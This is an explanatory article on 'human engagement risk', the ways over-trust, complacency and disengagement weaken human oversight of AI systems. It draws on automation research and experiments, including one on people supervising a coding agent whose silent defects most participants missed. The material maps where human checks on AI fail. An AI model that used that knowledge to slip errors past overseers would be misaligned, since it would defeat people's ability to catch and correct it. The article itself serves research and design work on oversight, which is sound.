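# Human engagement risk in AI products: how over-trust and disengagement cause harm, and what keeps people ready to intervene

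## What human engagement risk means

Human engagement risk is the risk that the way people engage with an AI product leads to harm. For example, an insurance company might use an AI system to read incoming claims and draft decisions, which a reviewer approves or sends back. She reviews about 400 drafts a day. Most need no correction, so by mid-afternoon she is reading only the first line of each before approving it. When the system misreads a date and drafts a refusal of a valid claim, she approves it and the customer isn't paid.

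The company had put her there to catch that draft. Many AI products rely on the same arrangement, often called a "human in the loop", in which the system does the work and a person steps in when it is wrong. A partly automated car has a driver behind the wheel, and a coding assistant has a programmer who reviews its code. Experts at a series of workshops run by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine doubted that this is enough to prevent serious failures, according to TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*. One reason they gave is that people may misjudge more often than the systems they oversee.

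Over-trust means trusting a system more than its reliability in the task warrants. Disengagement is a drop in the attention or effort a person gives to a task that a system is doing. Over-trust often leads to disengagement, but a person can disengage without trusting the system. For example, a reviewer who must check 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and she will skim at that pace even if she thinks poorly of the system. Telling reviewers the system's error rate might correct over-trust, but it would not change the quota.

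### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "human engagement risk" comes from Ovetta Sampson, a designer who led a team at Google that built machine-learning tools. According to her biography on Truman State University's *Foundation Board* pages, she left Google in 2025 and founded Right AI, a consultancy that helps organizations minimize "human engagement risks". She was already using the phrase in October 2024, when O'Neill interviewed her for a podcast (*Understanding human engagement risk when designing AI and GenAI user experiences*, 2024). She argued that designers have to plan for the fact that the user and the machine can both make decisions in machine-learning products, whereas ordinary software carries out what the user decides.

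Her example was a self-driving car. She thought the person inside had to stay awake as long as humans still drove any cars on the road, including that one. During that time, the designer needs a feedback loop, meaning something that happens when the algorithm is wrong. She described a car that hits somebody pushing a bicycle because it could work out the pace of a walker and the pace of a cyclist, but not the two together. She was probably alluding to a fatal crash of an Uber test car. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts* recounts that the car's driver was not ready to take over.

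Sampson later used the phrase more broadly. In *CX Pulse Check*, Walters (2025) interviewed her about AI in customer service, and she brought up human engagement risks while discussing biased outputs. She said that a company can mitigate these risks but never eliminate them. A month later, in the talk *Managing the Human Engagement Risks of AI*, Sampson (2025) warned designers that automation bias can make people over-trust a system, and urged them to signal uncertainty clearly and keep users in control. Most of the talk covered other matters, such as adversarial testing and the documentation of training data. *Ovetta Sampson* (2026), an unsigned summary of a keynote, gives the fullest statement of scope. It describes the risks as failures in how people interact with AI outputs: over-reliance, misunderstanding, or the exclusion of certain groups of users. The summary's details may not all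 be reliable, since it credits her with more than a decade at Google, which doesn't fit her own account of starting in AI design at IDEO in 2016.

Human engagement risk is a practitioner's term, and its public documentation is thin, consisting mostly of talks, interviews and other people's summaries of them. Rosenfeld Media's *Managing the Human Engagement Risks of AI (Ovetta Sampson)*, the reading list for the 2025 talk, has a single work that Sampson cited in the presentation, a Google guide to documenting datasets. The guide is useful for auditing a model but has little to do with whether anybody is watching it. Product teams can use Sampson's framework as a prompt for a design review, but it is not a measured quantity.

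From here on, "human engagement risk" covers only over-trust and disengagement. Bias in a model's outputs and the exclusion of user groups are also serious problems, but they are studied separately, and a more attentive reviewer would probably not fix most cases of either.

Software companies usually mean something else by "engagement". Their engagement metrics count how long people spend in an app or how often they come back. The claims reviewer scores highly on these metrics because she is logged in all day and clicks 400 times, but her score can rise even as she pays less attention. Writers on responsible AI use the word in other ways too. Imperial College London's *Responsible AI in the workplace* uses it for employees' motivation, and Thomson Reuters uses it for consultation with the people whose rights a system affects.

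Technology companies more often write about "overreliance", which overlaps heavily with over-trust, as in Microsoft's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. It named overreliance among the emerging risks of AI, though not among the five that the experts rated most severe. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks overall and assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers and governance bodies. Sampson similarly treats the inattentive driver as a design problem.

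### The established terms

Automation researchers have older and more exact terms. One is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. The claims reviewer shows it in the afternoon, when she reads a fraction of what she read in the morning even though the system makes just as many mistakes. A low rate of checking doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks one output in fifty may be checking enough if errors are rare and do little harm.

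Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than other evidence, including one's own judgement. For example, a doctor listens to a patient's chest and suspects pneumonia, sees that a diagnostic program ranks bronchitis first, and treats for bronchitis. She was paying attention and had the right answer. Her mistake was trusting the program over what she had heard, so a reminder to stay alert would not have helped much.

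Either tendency can produce two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture that the software left unmarked. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong output, as the reviewer did when she approved the refusal. Commission errors are easier to find afterwards because the wrong decision is on file and the customer may complain about it. An unmarked fracture leaves nothing in the software's record for an auditor to question.

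The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person who has lost track of what a system is doing takes over slowly or poorly. For example, a driver who looks up from her phone when the car sounds an alarm needs time to work out where the other cars are and why the alarm went off. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) ties the problem to low situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what will happen next. The causes it lists include poor feedback from the system and "lowered human engagement" when the system does more of the task. That is close to what engagement means here, and the research cited for it goes back to 1995.

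Skill loss is a decline in the ability to do a task unaided after a system has been doing it. For example, an analyst lets an assistant write her database queries for a year, and when the service goes down she can't write one herself. A driver distracted by her phone still knows how to drive and will recover once she has looked around, but the analyst needs practice, and would need it even if she had attentively read every query the assistant wrote.

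All of these fall short of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. A translator who knows that her software is good at weather reports and poor at contracts will skim the weather reports and read the contracts word by word. She is right to trust the software more for some tasks than for others. People can also trust a system too little and redo work it had done properly. That wastes time and can introduce new mistakes, but it is a different problem from the one discussed here.

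### Approving each action and supervising a stream of them

The reviewer must approve each decision before it goes out. The driver of a partly automated car supervises while the car steers, and it keeps steering unless she intervenes. Engineers sometimes call this second arrangement "on the loop". AI coding agents can work either way. An agent may ask permission before every command, or it may work through a long task whether or not the programmer is watching.

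The difference matters most when the person is no longer paying attention. Under approval, the work stops if the reviewer leaves her desk, which causes only a delay. If she stays but stops reading, each approval still goes through under her name, so the typical failure is a commission error. Under supervision, the person has to intervene on her own initiative, often with little time, and the typical failure is to do nothing. If she walks away, the system keeps running unchecked, and an outside observer may not notice until something breaks.

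Supervision also makes it harder to notice that something needs attention, whereas an approval request appears on the screen and requires a response. The National Academies committee expects people who oversee highly automated systems to have low situation awareness in normal operation, while they attend to other tasks, and to need high awareness when something unusual happens. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. A clearer display of what the system is doing helps only once the person is looking at it.

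Asking for approval every time is not always possible or effective. The committee points out that in cybersecurity, a system may have to act before a person could respond. People also tend to review requests less carefully over time. A programmer who faces a permission request every few seconds may come to grant them all by reflex, in effect supervising a stream of actions rather than judging each one. Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes people reason about a case before they can accept the system's answer. The committee also found that leaving people part of the task improves their awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

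### From disengagement to harm

Disengagement does no damage by itself. For harm to follow, the system has to make an error that matters. The person then has to miss it, or notice it and be unable to correct it in time. Finally, nothing else may stop the error before it reaches someone. The steps can go into a simple formula:

errors that get through = n × e × (1 − d × r) × (1 − s)

Here n is the number of outputs and e is the share that are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of the system's errors that the person detects, and r is the share of those detected errors that she corrects. Some other safeguard stops a share s of the remaining errors. Disengagement and over-trust lower d. Skill loss lowers r and often d, since it is hard to spot mistakes in work you can no longer do. The out-of-the-loop problem mainly lowers r, because the driver who hears the alarm notices the trouble but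 reacts too late.

It is easy to misuse the formula by treating its terms as independent. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 1% are wrong. A reviewer who catches and corrects 90% of the errors lets one through each day. The company then installs a better system with an error rate of 0.2%, which makes two errors a day instead of ten. If the reviewer still caught 90%, one error would get through every five days. But if her catch rate drops to 40% because she finds so little to correct, 1.2 errors get through each day, slightly more than before. These numbers are invented, and a real catch rate might not fall that far. But the National Academies report gives reason to expect some drop, because the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice what they need to know and take over.

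Few organizations know their catch rate, the share of errors their reviewers catch. They can count the caught errors, but they don't learn about the missed ones until somebody complains. A reviewer who sends nothing back may have had no errors to find or may not be paying attention. Organizations can test this with seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the work stream to see whether the reviewer catches them.

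The last safeguard in the chain may be another person, an automated test or a machine that overrides the first decision. US Air Force fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, but the National Academies committee notes that it may also increase the risk of complacency. Adding a safeguard at the end of the chain can therefore make the person in the middle less vigilant. In the formula, s rises and d may fall. The safeguard is still worth adding when it is reliable and covers the errors that the person used to catch.

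Disengagement is often harmless, and people often buy automation so that they can do something else. Nobody needs to watch a spam filter sort advertisements, because a mistake does little harm and the user can recover the message. A programmer can safely ignore an agent's intermediate steps if a good set of tests will reject bad code at the end. On some tasks, the system is more accurate than the reviewer and her corrections make the results worse on average, so her attention is more useful elsewhere. Whether disengagement is harmless depends on how much damage errors would do and what else would stop them, and both can change when a company uses the same tool for a new purpose. If a company decides that nobody needs to review the output, it should stop listing the reviewer as a safeguard, because otherwise managers and customers will keep relying on a check that nobody performs.

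## Theories of why people stop checking reliable systems

Researchers have offered several explanations for why someone like the claims reviewer reads less and less of what a reliable system produces, and these lead to different remedies. Showing her the system's mistakes should help if she trusts it too much, but if she is too busy with other work, she may already know about the mistakes and still not check.

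### Bainbridge on the tasks left over

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever is left, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, still teach this as a drawback of automating everything a machine can do.

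The operator's main remaining tasks are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators don't monitor equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log so that they had to look, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, reviewers whose company makes them tick a box saying "I have read this draft" can tick it without reading the draft.

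Attention alone would not be enough for an operator to check a computer's decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check the result.

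Taking over is hard because the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over from a failed controller has to act at once. The controller may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. For example, if a pipe leaks slowly, the controller might open a valve a little further each hour to keep the pressure steady. The operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the pressure collapses.

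Bainbridge's account predicts that even conscientious people will miss failures, so telling them to try harder won't help much. It also predicts that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get so little practice. The account allows for operators who don't want to let the machine do the work. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were there.

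Her argument fits some AI products better than others. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events, which is closer to the job of a driver in a partly automated car than to that of the claims reviewer, who gets a new draft every 72 seconds. Alarms are also harder to build for AI products. A plant alarm can go off when a temperature passes a limit, but AI output often has no simple limit to test. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI assistants and notes that generative AI can produce plausible output that is false.

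### Lee and See on trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explained how a good record leads people to stop checking. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust influences reliance, which is her actual use of the agent, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system. A nurse may trust an automatic dosing program and still set the dose by hand because the program takes too long to start.

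People learn how far to trust a system largely by watching it work, and in most cases they have to rely on it before they can watch it. Once they trust it, they may monitor it less and see fewer of its faults, so their trust can keep growing while the faults continue. Suppose a reviewer reads all 100 of a system's drafts one month and finds ten errors. The next month she reads only 20 of 100 and finds two. The error rate is the same, but she may remember only that the number of errors she found fell from ten to two.

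Distrust can reinforce itself in the same way, because someone who never uses a system has little chance to learn that it has improved. Small differences in early experience can therefore grow into large differences in use. For example, a programmer whose coding assistant does well the first time she tries it might soon give it all her coding, while a colleague who sees it do badly might go back to writing all his own code.

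Besides calibration, Lee and See described the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A manager who feels about equally confident in a tool that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person's trust varies by function and moment or applies to the system as a whole. A translator who reads contracts closely and skims weather reports has high functional specificity.

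Trust also takes time to adjust, both after a fault and after a repair. As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer's trust closes a fifth of the gap to the system's true reliability each week, and an update lowers that reliability from 95% to 80%. After four weeks she still treats the system as about 86% reliable, even if she sees enough of its output to notice the change. Before she has any record to go on, her trust may rest on a description of what the system is for.

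On this theory, people should check more carefully once they have better information about where the system fails.

### Parasuraman and Manzey on attention

A person can also stop checking without any change in what she believes about the system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both mainly through attention. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems. The review concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a pharmacist checks a dispensing robot's labels while she answers the phone. The phone needs a response and the robot usually doesn't, so she looks at the labels less.

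The robot is nearly always right, so on most days nothing goes wrong when she looks away, and the habit gets stronger. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias can work in a similar way. A person who has already settled on the system's answer may look at the evidence against it without taking it in. The doctor in the earlier example who treated for bronchitis had examined the patient herself, but she may have stopped thinking about what she had heard once she saw the program's ranking.

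Under this theory, people should monitor much better when they have nothing else to do, but employers rarely want that arrangement. The National Academies committee described a multitasking effect, in which automation allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere. A company that gives the pharmacist's phone calls to someone else may get better checking but lose much of the saving that paid for the robot.

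### Endsley on better automation and harder takeovers

In 2017, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that more automation and more reliable automation leave people less able to take over. She called this the automation conundrum, and the National Academies report mentioned earlier took the point from her. By "more automation" she meant automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, takes a larger part in each decision or completes longer sequences of tasks.

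People lose situation awareness because they have little reason to monitor a reliable system and, when it does a whole job, little work that would keep them informed. For example, a programmer who writes a payment service herself knows why it retries a failed charge only once. If an agent writes, tests and deploys the service, she may learn about the retry rule only when customers complain about being charged twice. She then has to understand the code before she can fix it.

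According to Endsley, how the designer divides work between people and the machine matters, as does how much the machine does. The committee said that AI that helps people gather and combine information is the least likely to put them out of the loop, and AI that carries out an entire function, from collecting data to acting on it, is the most likely. It also cited work by Kaber and Endsley, which found that the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness, while the time they spent under automatic rather than manual control mainly affected their workload and willingness to take risks. A short break from automatic control might therefore do little for a person's awareness if the system then goes back to doing the whole job.

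Linda Onnasch and colleagues called a related pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results while the system works, but it makes people more dependent on it and can worsen their performance when it fails. Endsley's prediction is also about what happens when a person has to take over. A less reliable system wouldn't necessarily make an organization safer, because people would have to intervene more often.

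### The return on a person's own effort

The psychological theories describe limits on attention and judgement. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) showed in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a person without these limits might also do less as the AI improves. They adapted an economic model of authority within firms. In an invented example, a clothing company's buyer and its AI system both look for suppliers. The system finds the best supplier for the company with probability E, and the buyer finds a supplier with probability e, which depends on how hard she works.

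Suppose first that the system has the final say. The company uses its choice whenever it finds one and the buyer's choice otherwise. Her payoff, in the simplest version of the model, is:

E × β + (1 − E) × e − e²/2

She gets β, a number between 0 and 1, when the company uses the system's supplier, and 1 when it uses her own favourite. The last term is the cost of her effort, which rises faster the harder she works. A little more effort gains her 1 − E and costs her e, so she stops where the two are equal:

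e = 1 − E

If the system succeeds half the time, the buyer puts in an effort of 0.5, and if it succeeds 90% of the time, she puts in 0.1. Reducing her effort, which Athey and her co-authors described as falling asleep at the wheel, is a sensible choice because her search is usually wasted when the system has already found a supplier.

If the buyer has the final say, her best effort is 1 − βE. With β at 0.5 and a system that succeeds 90% of the time, she puts in 0.55, because finding a supplier now lets her overrule the system's choice. The more she likes what the system picks, the less having the final say raises her effort, and at β = 1 it doesn't raise it at all.

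A better system can leave the company worse off. The table covers the case where the system's choice is final and the buyer's favourite supplier is worth 80% as much to the company as the best one.

| Chance that the system finds the best supplier | Buyer's effort | Company's payoff, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 37.5% | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
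| 90% | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The company does worse with a mediocre system than with none, and breaks even only when the system succeeds 75% of the time. The exact figures depend on the assumed cost of effort, which is generous to the buyer because it implies that a buyer without the system always finds a supplier.

Athey and colleagues concluded that a company might sometimes prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even one biased against the worker's interests, so that people keep working. Bainbridge had warned against the similar idea of making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting it. Athey and colleagues' model leaves this problem out, since the worker in it knows exactly how good the system is. The model also concerns searching for good options rather than for errors. In its basic form, the system either finds the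 best option or finds nothing, so the worker never has to catch a wrong answer. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later ran an experiment with recruiters to test how AI quality affects effort.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is not an explanation, because the word only replaces one label with another. An investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of his complacency. The explanation sounds psychological, but it identifies no testable process and can be made to fit almost any accident after the fact.

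Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, and she should look least often at those that rarely fail. Even if she divides her attention as well as possible, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

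How often a claims reviewer should check drafts depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose reading a draft properly takes effort she values at 50 cents and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses costs her $20 in lost bonus. When 10% of drafts are wrong, reading one is worth $1.60 to her (0.10 × 0.80 × $20), so she reads it. When 1% are wrong, reading one is worth only 16 cents, so she skims. But if each missed error costs the company $500, reading a draft at that 1% error rate is worth $4 to the company. Her rate of checking is rational for her but much too low for her employer. The company could fix this by changing what a missed error costs her or by paying her for the time she spends reading, but calling her complacent wouldn't lead it to either fix.

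In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors that trust in automation, situation awareness and mental workload are scientific concepts backed by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from how well people perform. For example, an experimenter can record how often people look at a display before a failure, then check whether those who looked less were more likely to miss it. The prediction could turn out false, so the explanation isn't circular.

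That is a good answer to Dekker and Hollnagel for studies that measure attention separately, but it works less well for accident reports in which investigators infer a state of mind from the outcome. It also doesn't answer much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because a record of where people looked shows that they checked less, but not that they checked too little. Questionnaires don't resolve this either. In one experiment that Lee and See cited, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggested that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

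### When a lower catch rate means more harm

A reviewer can become much less vigilant while the people she protects become safer. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 10% are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the 100 errors and misses 20. The company then installs a system that is wrong only 1% of the time, and her catch rate falls to 30%. She now misses seven of the ten errors in 1,000 outputs, which is still fewer than the 20 she missed before.

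More errors get through only when the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the system's error rate falls. In this example, the error rate fell tenfold, but a reviewer who catches 80% of errors already misses one in five, so her miss rate can rise at most fivefold. Even if she stopped reading altogether, only ten errors would get through. In the earlier example, more errors got through because the reviewer started by catching 90%, and her miss rate rose sixfold while the error rate fell only fivefold.

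With the numbers used here, total harm rises only if something else also increases, such as the number of outputs or the severity of the errors. If the company likes the better system enough to run 3,000 outputs through it, there are 30 errors and the reviewer misses 21, one more than she missed at the start. If the company instead raises the limit on the claims the system may handle, each error could cost about three times as much, and seven missed errors would then do more harm than the original 20. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accordingly judge human oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

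The company might also give the system harder work. Suppose it moves from lost luggage to disputed injury claims and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. At the original volume of 1,000, the reviewer misses 21 errors if she still catches 30%. She may well catch fewer, because a misjudged injury is harder to spot than a wrong flight number. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. Her catch rate can therefore fall even when she is paying full attention.

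## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Experimenters decide when the system will fail, so they can count the failures people miss. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how much other work people have, and see which theory predicts the result. In a monitoring experiment, the system does the work and the person has to notice when it goes wrong, whereas in an advice experiment, the system recommends an answer and the person decides.

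### Steady reliability and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

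After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. Both groups had the same three jobs, so workload alone can't explain the difference. Some of the constant routines caught many malfunctions and others caught few, so a steady record, even a poor one, may be enough to make people check less. One possible remedy is to return control to the person at intervals, so that her job changes even when the system doesn't.

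When people had only the automation to monitor, they detected its failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later theory that people neglect an automated task when other tasks need their attention. A company whose reviewer misses errors could test whether her other work is the cause by taking it away for a week, putting some known errors in her queue and seeing whether she catches more of them.

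### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Experiments on how much of a task to automate have given conflicting results, partly because most are small. In 2014, Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of these experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only offers a diagnosis, and an infusion pump that delivers the treatment is more automated still. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each study and averaged the rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

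| Measure | Studies with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Three of the four results are statistically significant, and the workload result falls just short. But a rank correlation shows only the direction of an effect and how consistent it is, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much worse a breakdown would be if she automated one more step. The studies' results also conflicted. More automation improved situation awareness in two of the 11 studies that measured it.

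The first two rows show the lumberjack effect. In these rows, "broke down" means that the automation stopped altogether and the person had to do the task by hand, not that the person had to spot a subtle error. That may explain why the number of other tasks made no apparent difference across the 18 studies, although it had mattered so much in 1993. A person with nothing else to do may see at once that the system has stopped and still struggle to take over.

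The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies that compared systems for analysing information with systems that also chose an action. In these studies, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 deserves caution because, judging by the study-by-study results, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

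### Drivers watching for hazards

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton found that drivers missed hazards even when monitoring was their only task. Sixty licensed drivers, who took part for course credit, sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself down a foggy road at 60 miles an hour. They had to press a button when they saw a car at an intersection sticking out into their lane, a hazard the automated system could not detect. About one in 19 of the cars waiting at intersections stuck out, by 15 inches. Each waiting car was visible for a third of a second, and a new one appeared every two or four seconds.

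Even in the first ten minutes, the drivers' success rate was at best close to 88%, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Their accuracy then fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive. Most of the drop came between the first and second ten minutes, well before the half-hour limit Bainbridge cited. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by the same researchers, had reported a similar decline.

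Drivers in the experiment did worse when cars appeared more often and when they couldn't predict which side of the road to look at. They also reported a high workload and rising distress. Greenlee and his co-authors concluded that constant monitoring overloads people, so that even a driver who does exactly what the manual asks will get worse at it. However, the overload theory also predicts a steeper decline under heavier demands, and the difference in slope was not statistically significant. DeLucia suggested a different cause in the Rice University announcement, saying that drivers may get used to the car doing the work and become complacent. The experiment doesn't support that explanation, because if boredom were the problem, having more to look at should have helped.

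These drivers had a single task, as did the people who detected failures efficiently in 1993. The most likely reason the results differ is how hard the hazards were to see. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had people look away from the road for various lengths of time and then showed them a road scene. The time spent looking away affected neither the share of imminent hazards they detected nor how fast they reacted. Glaser and colleagues concluded that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically. A bumper 15 inches over the line in fog is harder to see and probably doesn't capture attention in the same way.

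It is also unclear how much partial automation makes drivers look away from the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings, with only some studies showing a marked increase in off-road glances.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes classic vigilance experiments, in which signals are brief, from screening work such as reading mammograms, in which the image stays in view until the reader has finished. The same difference separates a driver, who has to catch a hazard as it passes, from a claims reviewer, who can keep a draft on the screen until she has finished with it.

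People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

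Total misses still fell, from 35 to three in every 1,000 searches. But some errors are much rarer than one in a hundred, and for those, total misses can rise as the error gets rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If those rates held exactly at the two thresholds, a player searching 10,000 bags would miss the more common item eight times and the rarer one 11 times. Players seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared. A reviewer might likewise stay alert to the misread dates she sees every week but miss the one claim that the system has filed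 under the wrong person.

Researchers first attributed the effect to a growing readiness to answer "nothing there". Eye tracking later showed that people often never look directly at the rare target, and sometimes look at it and dismiss it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wandering attention also explains the effect. Sixty people searched about 1,400 displays online for a letter T among Ls, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This suggests that people drift off, whereas Greenlee's drivers seemed overloaded. The two tasks differed a great deal, and people's reports of their own mind wandering may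 be unreliable.

Experience and training don't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people who show it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. These findings all come from searches of images. The results may differ for errors in prose or code, because a reader often has to work out that something is wrong rather than see it.

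### Supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a monitoring experiment with an AI agent that writes code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks. In each task, the agent wrote a function straight into the file, and the participant had to get it past automatic checks before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had a defect that failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

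Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, which they had to do before they could move on. They found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
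| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" at the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The programmers were about equally confident whether or not they had found the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking them if they were sure. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

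They had not simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and their counts show where the 43 failures happened:

- In six, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, she did only generic checking, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own work.
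- In five, she tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In five, she produced output that exposed the defect and didn't see what it meant.
- In four, she recognized the defect and failed to fix it.

The refund task shows why generic checking fails. The agent's code ignored refunds, so an example without a refund gave the right total however often anyone ran it. A participant who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the balance wasn't zero. Participants recognized about 45% of the silent defects and corrected nearly 90% of those they recognized, so most of the loss was in the catch rate from the earlier formula.

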